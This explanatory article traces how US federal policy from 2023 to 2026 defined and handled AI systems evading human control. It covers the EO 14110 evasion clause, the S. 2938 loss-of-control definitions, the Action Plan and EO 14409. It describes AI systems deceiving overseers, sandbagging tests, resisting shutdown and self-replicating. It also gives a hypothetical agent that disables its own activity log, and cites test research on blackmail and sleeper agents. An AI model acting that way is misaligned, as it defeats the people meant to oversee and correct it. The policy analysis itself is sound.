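# How US federal policy has framed AI systems evading human control, 2023 to 2026

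## 2023 to 2024: Executive Order 14110 names evasion of human control

Loss of control, in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), is a situation in which an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators intend and they cannot readily correct or stop it. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malicious software is misusing it. An AI system that switches off its own activity log to finish a task, and keeps going when its engineers try to halt it, is out of control even if everyone involved meant well. The two can overlap, since someone may deliberately release a system that nobody can then recall. They need different remedies, because screening customers and blocking dangerous requests help against misuse but do very little about a system that misbehaves while its own developer is using it.

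AI evasion of human control entered US federal policy in October 2023, when the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made it part of the legal definition of a class of powerful AI models. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can require them to write guidance, run tests or exercise powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot create a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Any duty it places on a private company needs a basis in the Constitution or existing law. A later president can revoke an order without Congress's approval, as happened to this one in January 2025. Federal review of AI models returned only in June 2026, with Executive Order 14409, which focused mainly on cyberattacks.

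Most federal documents on AI discuss safety, security and risk in similar terms. Four questions help distinguish them: whether the text names loss of control, whether its drafters feared a person or the AI system itself, what a company or agency must do as a result, and who can compel it to act. Executive Order 14110 names loss of control, but it is much less clear about the source of the threat, the required action and who can enforce it.

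### The hearings and promises of 2023

On May 16, 2023, some months before the order, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law, chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal, heard testimony on the subject from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing for Tech Policy Press, quotes Altman as suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities. His opening statement referred to the risks of increasingly powerful models but did not specify whether those risks would come from the models or from their users. Christina Montgomery of IBM called AI at its core "just a tool" and told the senators, "These systems are within our control today." She said Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

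The hearing of July 25 went much further. A second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Blumenthal opening with the public's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous self-replicating" and treating that fear as reasonable. He wanted a new agency that would also fund research into countermeasures, and his example was an AI that in effect resists any attempt to turn it off. A press release from his office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quotes his warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it". The first topic in the release was election security, which suggests how wide a range of concerns the hearing covered.

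Among the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, most clearly distinguished misuse from loss of control. He said severe harm could come about intentionally, through malicious people, or unintentionally, if a system "develops strategies that are misaligned with our values and norms". He listed four things that governments could act on: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems are aligned (whether they behave as developers and users intend), how much raw intellectual power they have, and how much scope people give them to act, for instance over the internet. Limits on access mostly address misuse, while alignment mostly addresses loss of control. Bengio tied raw power to algorithms, data and computing resources, and the White House would eventually measure computing.

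Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorted the risks by date. Bias, privacy and misinformation were the short-term ones, misuse of AI in science and engineering came next, and the possibility that models might threaten humanity "as they become truly autonomous" was long-term. He then spent his few minutes on the middle group, and above all on biological weapons, where he expected substantial risk within two to three years. It was a defensible choice for a short statement. It also anticipated the order of priority in nearly every federal document that followed, with weapons first and autonomy somewhere behind. (The third witness was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.)

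In the week before the July hearing, seven AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. Blumenthal, who counted eight commitments, thanked the president but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He pointed out that on several of the gravest issues, the companies had promised only to give attention to the problem.

### What made a model "dual-use"

Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, went beyond promises by creating a reporting duty for a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines the category by several criteria, and a model must meet all of them.

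The developer must have trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from labels people have attached. The model must be applicable across a wide range of contexts and contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. These requirements describe large general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots, and exclude, for example, a small program that reads X-rays.

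The remaining element is danger: the model must show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The second possibility matters because fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can change what a model will do, sometimes very cheaply. The definition therefore covers a model even if its developer has fitted technical barriers to keep users away from the unsafe capabilities. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a later report on downloadable models from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites research in which removing the safety features from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200.

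The order then gives three examples of dangerous tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second is enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The third, item (iii), is the evasion clause, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Because the words "such as by" introduce the list, a model that posed some other serious risk could qualify too.

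### Reading the evasion clause

The noun "evasion" in item (iii) has no subject. Somebody or something evades human control, and the drafters did not specify who or what.

On one reading, a person evades control with the model's help. For example, a trader might use a model to disguise automated transactions from an auditor. The grammar gives this reading some support, because in the two neighbouring items the model assists people by lowering a barrier for non-experts and enabling operations, and "permitting" looks like a verb of the same kind. The sentence about safeguards also supports it, because safeguards that stop *users* from exploiting unsafe capabilities would be irrelevant if the model itself were evading control.

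On the other reading, the AI system itself evades the people in charge of it. The phrase "human control" fits this reading better, since it would be an odd way to describe one person's control over another. Elsewhere in the order, the Biden administration asked for test results on "self-replication or propagation", which are things a system does. Its definition of red-teaming (structured testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws) also mentions unforeseen or undesirable system behaviours separately from misuse.

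The best evidence is an endnote in NTIA's July 2024 report, which describes item (iii) as the risk "that AI systems will evade human control" and gives deception, obfuscation and self-replication as examples of how they might do it. The endnote is not binding and appeared nine months after the order. But NTIA is part of the department that had to carry out the reporting duty, and the endnote treats the AI system as the actor without any sign that this was controversial. The second reading is therefore the better one, though the order's wording is broad enough to cover both.

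NTIA's gloss also widened the clause. The order mentions only deception and obfuscation, while NTIA wrote "for instance" and added self-replication. The drafters gave no reason for their narrower wording. One plausible reason is that concealment defeats oversight, whereas engineers can see a system that openly refuses an instruction, and in 2023 they could simply switch it off. But under this wording, Blumenthal's machine that resists being turned off would fall outside item (iii) if it resisted openly. So would a system that copied itself to another computer in plain view, or one that acted too fast for anyone to intervene. A lawyer could include these cases only by arguing that "such as by" leaves room for other serious risks.

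The order sets no test for item (iii), and it is not obvious what evidence would satisfy it. Candidates might include a model that gives its operators false reports of what it has done, writes code whose purpose a reviewer cannot work out, or deliberately performs badly when it detects that it is being tested. A single lie would presumably not be enough, since the definition requires a high level of performance. But the definition covers ability, not inclination, so a model that testers could easily train to deceive its overseers skilfully would qualify even if it had never done so unprompted. More models can therefore qualify, and qualifying is a weaker guide to which ones are likely to cause trouble. Amodei had told the Senate in July, as Hendrix records, that it was not easy to detect all the bad behaviours a system is capable of without first deploying it widely. Detection is hardest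 when the behaviour is hiding things from testers.

### Computing power as the trigger

In practice, nobody needed to resolve these puzzles to know which companies had to report. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them, disclose who held the model weights (the stored parameters) and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests.

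Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote testing guidance, a company had to report the results of any tests it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. That list omits deception, although it is the first means of evasion named in the definition. The requirement covered only tests a company had already conducted, so it did not oblige companies to test for self-replication. Companies also had to describe any safety measures they had taken, but a bad result did not oblige them to fix a model or hold back its release.

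The order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data.

A common rule of thumb shows how large the general threshold is. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the error. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

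6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would need about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-fourteenth of the threshold. Suppose testers found that this smaller model was highly capable of deception. It would meet every element of the definition, including the evasion clause, but its developer would not have to report it under the interim threshold. The trillion-parameter model would have to be reported even if nobody had ever seen it deceive anyone.

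Computing clusters had a separate threshold, which combined a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networking. At that rate, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

A good argument for counting operations is that a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it begins, whereas nobody can test a model's honesty before the model exists. But fixed numbers go out of date, as the drafters recognised when they told Commerce to update them. NTIA's *Recommendations* notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B had too few parameters, at 8 billion, to meet the definition, yet outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA thought such measures useful as a first filter and wanted the government to add others, including tested capabilities.

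### The objection that the danger was speculative

NTIA wrote its report because the order had asked for advice on dual-use models whose weights anyone can download. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions permanently, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The public safety chapter covers two of the order's three dangers, weapons and cyberattacks, while the third, evasion of human control, appears in an endnote.

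In it, NTIA called loss of control an "as-yet speculative risk" and said that harm would probably require AI systems more capable than any then known, with wider permissions and resources than people were giving them. Agents, which are AI systems that use software and networks to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could not yet manage complex or open-ended work on their own. The agency quoted an early 2024 assessment that agents did well at the video game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use, and that research often aimed at specific tasks such as booking flights. NTIA therefore decided that it could not yet discuss the matter in any depth. Montgomery's remark the year before that the systems were within our control rests on much the same view.

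This was a fair description of agents in mid-2024, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving the subject out, because NTIA did not apply the same standard to weapons. NTIA stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could already find on the internet. Yet it gave that risk, which also depended on future models, several pages and a worked monitoring template. The lack of an agreed measure for evasion was a reason to start developing one, even if weapons already offered something to measure, such as the expertise and materials a person needs. NTIA warned that, without better monitoring, evidence of a risk might arrive only after developers had built or released the models that posed it. Bengio had made a similar case to the Senate in 2023, arguing that preparation should start early because it would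 take time and human-level AI might be only five years away.

NTIA acknowledged part of this reply in the endnote, which says that people who download a model can remove its superficial safeguards and deploy it with more permissions than its developer intended. Those steps could make a system that is harmless in the laboratory hard to control outside it, and they bear directly on the downloadable models the report was about.

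### The proposed rule and the security memorandum

The Commerce Department had begun collecting information in January 2024, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to create a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Any company that conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have to notify the bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. A separate survey would cover biological models. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

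The proposed rule copies the evasion clause word for word into its definitions, but the reporting trigger does not depend on it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the definition in its explanation of the rule, it stopped just before the three examples. It justified the rule in terms of defence supply, saying the government needed to know whether American models would be available to military manufacturers, whether they were reliable enough to avoid dangerous accidents, and whether foreign adversaries or terrorists might steal or misuse them. The bureau's public announcement similarly cited safety and reliability, resistance to cyberattacks, and limiting the risk of misuse. These explanations treat unintended behaviour as a product defect. The proposal also kept the request for test results on self-replication, in a passage about hostile actors and dangerous capabilities. It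 had the strongest enforcement powers of any text in the period, because the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand records and sworn testimony, but it could not compel changes to a model.

The last major document of the period used different wording and relied on voluntary testing. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 24, 2024) put the AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in charge of testing frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The institute was to assess risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy".

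The provision does not define system autonomy. A later instruction to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days comes closest to explaining it. Besides help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, testers were to examine whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities. These criteria are more concrete than the evasion clause, and a tester could design an exercise around them. But they describe something different from evasion, because a system can work for days without supervision and still stop when told to, while one with very little independence can mislead the person reading its output. The word "malicious" also leaves the earlier ambiguity unresolved, since the malice could belong to the model or to whoever gave it the task.

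The memorandum's more detailed instructions say less about autonomy. The list of topics on which the institute should write guidance for developers includes biological and chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, harassment and impersonation, and the prevention of malicious or improper use, but not autonomy. The memorandum assigned classified tests for cyber threats to the National Security Agency and for nuclear and radiological threats to the Department of Energy, with a further programme for chemical and biological threats, but it gave no agency a comparable assignment for systems that escape control. All of the institute's own testing depended on the companies' cooperation. If it found that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", it was to send the finding and any recommendations to the developer, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay the model's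 release.

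## 2025: revocation, the AI Action Plan and a Senate bill that defines loss of control

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its evasion clause, on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is one of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148. Its opening section justifies the whole list by citing diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and gives no reason related to AI.

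The White House gave its reasons three days later, when it issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and gave three presidential advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. A fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), called the Biden order dangerous because it hindered innovation and imposed on companies "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Neither document mentions the possibility that an AI system might evade its operators.

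### What lapsed and what survived

The revocation immediately ended the Commerce Department's instruction to demand reports from developers and the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The reporting rule proposed in September 2024 had not been finalized, and the presidential order supporting it was no longer in force. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, which is a statute.

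Executive Order 14179 required officials to review all other work done under the old order, and agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The only standard for a conflict was the general aim of dominance, which left the reviewers a great deal of discretion. The budget office had 60 days to make two memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI consistent with that aim. Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden policy had required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them.

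The October 2024 National Security Memorandum, which included a request for tests of "system autonomy", was not among the 78 actions that Executive Order 14148 revoked. The order gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The request for autonomy tests therefore remained in place, pending that review, after the evasion clause was revoked.

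Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest public explanation of the change at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to extracts in RedState's sympathetic account, *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity, and he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He later added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", only that focus mattered. The threats he named elsewhere in the speech all came from people who might steal or misuse American technology, or from hostile governments that use AI for surveillance and censorship.

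### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

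The 2024 memorandum had assigned the institute the same three subjects in the same order, followed by system autonomy, which Lutnick's list omits. The phrase "such as" leaves room for autonomy, but the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to add, since NTIA had called loss of control speculative the year before. A risk that nobody is assigned to test for is also unlikely to be demonstrated until something goes wrong. The statement does mention "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which could describe a deceptive model, but only in connection with foreign adversaries' AI systems.

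Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece carried by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about the institution, which kept testing models by agreement with their makers, but Carvao's reading is closer to the evidence on loss of control.

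### The AI Action Plan: research on control, tests for weapons

The action plan that Trump had ordered came out on July 23, 2025. It consists of recommendations to federal agencies and creates no duty for developers. Two passages in different parts of the plan are relevant to loss of control, based on the copy in an archive of AI policy documents, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The first, under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", is in the pillar on accelerating innovation. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output, and robustness is a model's ability to keep working on hostile or unusual inputs. The plan does not define "control". It argues that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence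 and other work "where lives are at stake". Better research would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in such settings. The plan therefore recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, priority for the topic in the next national research strategy, and a hackathon in which academics would test systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

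Most of this suggests that "control" here means reliability. The concern is that commanders cannot trust the tool, so the military will be unable to use it. Even "use control" may refer to controlling people's use of AI, since in nuclear weapons policy the term covers measures that allow authorised use and prevent unauthorised use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise tied the passage to the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work.

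The plan's research programme to advance "AI control systems" is some evidence that it covers models evading human control. Among safety researchers, AI control means safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get around them, and a programme manager could fund that work under the plan. But the passage does not mention deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown, and a manager who funded only work on accuracy would also be following the plan.

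The second passage, in the pillar on international diplomacy and security, is about evaluating frontier models. The AI Action Plan warns of "novel national security risks" in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, as well as new security vulnerabilities. CAISI is to test for these with developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber risks. One reason given is that American models offer a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan again mentions malicious behaviour by an AI system only as something to look for in adversaries' products.

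The plan therefore addresses control through research and weapons risks through testing. Apart from the hackathon, it gives no agency the job of checking whether an American frontier model deceives its overseers or resists correction, and it does not replace the evasion clause. The nearest substitute is a sentence in the introduction that commits the government to preventing misuse and theft and to monitoring "for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the sentence. Its wording is broad enough to include loss of control, along with almost any other risk.

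Another section, on incident response, could matter more in an emergency. It recommends adding AI to the standards and playbooks that agencies use when computer systems fail or are attacked, which would help whatever caused the failure. In the CNAS commentary, Janet Egan welcomed the section and compared AI with nuclear energy, where a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress. Her colleague Morgan Peirce thought it insufficient for a cyber emergency because it relied on sharing information and did not have government and industry plan and train together beforehand.

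### The off-switch proposal and two readings of the plan

During the consultation before the plan, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a mandatory off-switch for advanced AI systems. The duty would have fallen on developers and applied to the AI system itself, and an inspector could in principle have checked compliance by asking for a demonstration. It would also have covered a system that resists openly, which the evasion clause did not. However, a switch in a company's data centre cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computers, and the action plan encourages developers to release models that anyone can download. The plan contains neither the proposal nor a weaker version of it, such as a voluntary standard for shutting systems down.

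Several specialists nevertheless thought that the plan had kept much of the substance of earlier safety policy while dropping vocabulary the administration disliked. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, welcomed the plan's proposals for interpretability and control research, model evaluations and incident response. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), listed the section on national security evaluations first. Caleb Withers, in the CNAS commentary, was pleased that the government would create demand for "interpretable, controllable, and robust systems", and noted that CAISI's survival under Trump had at first been uncertain.

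*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, was more critical of the plan. It listed "Interpretability and Model Behavior" first among several high-stakes gaps that might need more federal involvement. This criticism seems unfair on interpretability, which has its own heading in the plan, but partly fair on model behaviour. The plan kept weapons and cyberattacks from the three dangers named in Executive Order 14110 but dropped evasion of human control. Its research programme may eventually produce better safeguards, but it does not specify what CAISI should test this year.

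The omission was a choice, since policy analysts commonly used the term. In a November report that acknowledged the administration's preference for innovation over restrictive regulation, CNAS (2025) listed "potential loss of control" with cyberattacks and biosecurity among the possible consequences that policymakers needed to take seriously.

### A hearing on China turns to rogue AI

Some members of Congress used blunter language. On June 25, four weeks before the plan, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". This account comes from the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who is quoted at length in *Congress Asks Better Questions* by the blogger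 thezvi. Wildeford thought the hearing was Congress's most serious discussion yet of highly advanced AI.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about research in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario, and about "sleeper agents", models that could behave normally for months before doing something harmful. These were experiments, not accidents, but they gave the committee findings to question witnesses about. Senators had lacked such findings in 2023, when the discussion was mostly about what future systems might do.

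One of those witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without getting safety right. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued for early federal rules to prevent worse ones later. According to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, he blamed regulatory overcorrection for the country's shortage of nuclear energy. Supporters of the administration's competitive aims could accept this argument for guardrails, which does not depend on how likely a machine uprising is.

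### How S. 2938 defines loss of control

On September 29, 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, with Blumenthal. Unlike the action plan, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario". The definition has seven clauses, and meeting any one of them is enough. The AI system is the subject of the verb in every clause, which avoids the ambiguity of the earlier evasion clause. The bill covers misuse separately, under weaponisation by foreign adversaries and terrorists.

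Two hypothetical cases illustrate the definition's scope. In the first, a hospital tells an AI scheduling tool never to give a nurse a shift of more than 12 hours. When the clocks change, a fault makes the tool assign a 13-hour shift, which a manager corrects that afternoon. In the second, a company tells an AI agent to reorganise a database and touch nothing else. The agent finds that its activity log is slowing the job, so it switches the log off and carries on.

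| Clause | What the AI system does | Scheduling fault | Agent that disables its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | Yes | Yes |
| B | Deviates from rules set by designers or operators | Yes | Yes |
| C | Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | No | Yes |
| D | Operates beyond the intended scope | Probably not | Yes |
| E | Pursues goals different from those intended | No | Probably not |
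| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | No | Yes |
| G | Otherwise behaves unpredictably, so as to harm humanity | No | No |

The agent meets the bill's definition of loss of control, and would meet it even if it had announced what it was doing, because clause F does not require concealment. Blumenthal's bill therefore covers the machine he described in 2023, one that resists being turned off.

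The scheduling fault should not count as loss of control, but clauses A and B cover it. A lawyer might object under clause A that the tool followed its programming exactly, including the error, but it still broke the hospital's rule, which is enough for clause B. The definition is too broad because only clause G requires harm, and no clause requires that people be unable to correct or stop the system. Deleting A and B would exclude the hospital's tool and still cover the agent, but it might also exclude some serious cases, such as a system that breaks a rule faster than anyone can intervene. It would be better to require that operators could not readily correct the behaviour. The agent might then fall outside the definition if an engineer restored the log within a minute, but the bill also counts attempts as incidents, so the near miss could still be recorded.

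The bill defines "scheming behavior" more narrowly, as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. A model that deliberately fails a test to look less capable would meet this definition, but an agent that disables its log and reports having done so probably would not, since it has deceived nobody. Scheming is harder to establish than a broken rule because "to deceive" implies a purpose, which testers would have to infer from what the model does.

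### What the bill would require

The first definition is broad, but this would do less damage than it might seem because the bill does not punish developers for loss-of-control scenarios. The definition is part of another term, "adverse AI incident", which also covers scheming, weaponisation, threats to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or labour markets. A new Energy Department programme would test advanced AI systems to estimate how likely such incidents are. Clauses A and B would make those estimates less useful. Every large model sometimes disobeys an instruction, so the measured likelihood of "loss of control" would be close to certainty for all of them, and Congress could learn very little from it about which ones were dangerous. The department could avoid this by reporting each clause separately.

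The duties would apply to anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. A smaller model highly skilled at deception would again be excluded. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold could easily become outdated.

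Covered developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over materials on request, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting those obligations. Breaking either rule would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The testers would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, report the results to developers and recommend ways to contain the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also prepare options for managing artificial superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The bill defines superintelligence partly by a potential capacity to modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

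This bar on release is far stronger than anything in Executive Order 14110, which required reports from developers but did not make a model's release depend on them. But developers only have to cooperate with the government's tests, and their models do not have to pass. A company could still sell a model that schemed throughout the tests. The bar also covers only release outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using such a model internally, where an agent may have access to its code and computers.

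The sponsors argue in the bill's statement of purpose that Congress needs empirical data before it decides how to regulate. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that loss of control is speculative, because the bill would gather evidence on the question. The White House fact sheet of January had already made the opposing case, condemning much lighter reporting duties as "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American leadership. Handing model weights to a government department would also give spies another place to steal them from, and the bill says little about how the department would protect them.

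The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A Pentagon committee on advanced AI

Congress did enact one measure on future AI systems in 2025, for the military. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. A few days earlier, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had reported the provision in the compromise text agreed by House and Senate negotiators. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most work requiring human thought, but Lawfare points out that the act does not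 define it.

The committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, analyse threats and write policies to reduce the risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, also writing for LawAI, describe the result as Pentagon policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including AGI. The committee could therefore study how commanders would keep control of such systems, which matters to a military that plans to use them. But its remit covers only the Defense Department's own policy, so it has no authority over how private companies build or test their models. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deadline for setting up the committee was April 1, 2026. It must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

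## 2026: federal review of AI models returns, aimed at cyberattacks

In March 2026 the Trump administration was still asking for very little. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short set of recommendations to Congress, proposed that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do and "any associated national security considerations", and that they make plans to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers. The framework does not specify the concerns. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* criticised it for omitting any safety evaluation of frontier models. This criticism seems fair, since an agency can understand a model's capabilities without having any right to test it. Yet by mid-June the administration had asked developers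 for access to unreleased models and had forced one company to withdraw a model from public use.

### Mythos and the turn towards testing

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had shared the model with 50 organisations so that they could find and fix holes in their software. The White House opposed a plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

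Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told federal testers to focus on "demonstrable" risks. Mythos presented such a risk, because testers can check whether an attack on software works.

Officials soon discussed much stronger measures. In early May, Axios reported that the administration might require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). A day later, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Some senior officials considered mandatory licensing like the Food and Drug Administration's, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

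Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on June 2, according to lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computers. One provision creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3, on the review of models, gave officials 60 days to set up the process.

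They first had to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) to measure AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask for a decision on a model while still building it. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release, although press reports often describe the period as a wait before the public gets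 the model.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead this work. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only among those they consult, and the order does not mention CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

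| Question | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name loss of control? | Yes, in the evasion clause | No |
| Whom or what did its drafters fear? | People and, on the better reading, the AI system itself | People who attack computers with AI |
| What must a developer do? | Report on training, security and test results | Nothing, though it may offer early access |
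| Who can compel a developer? | The Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act | Nobody, under this order |

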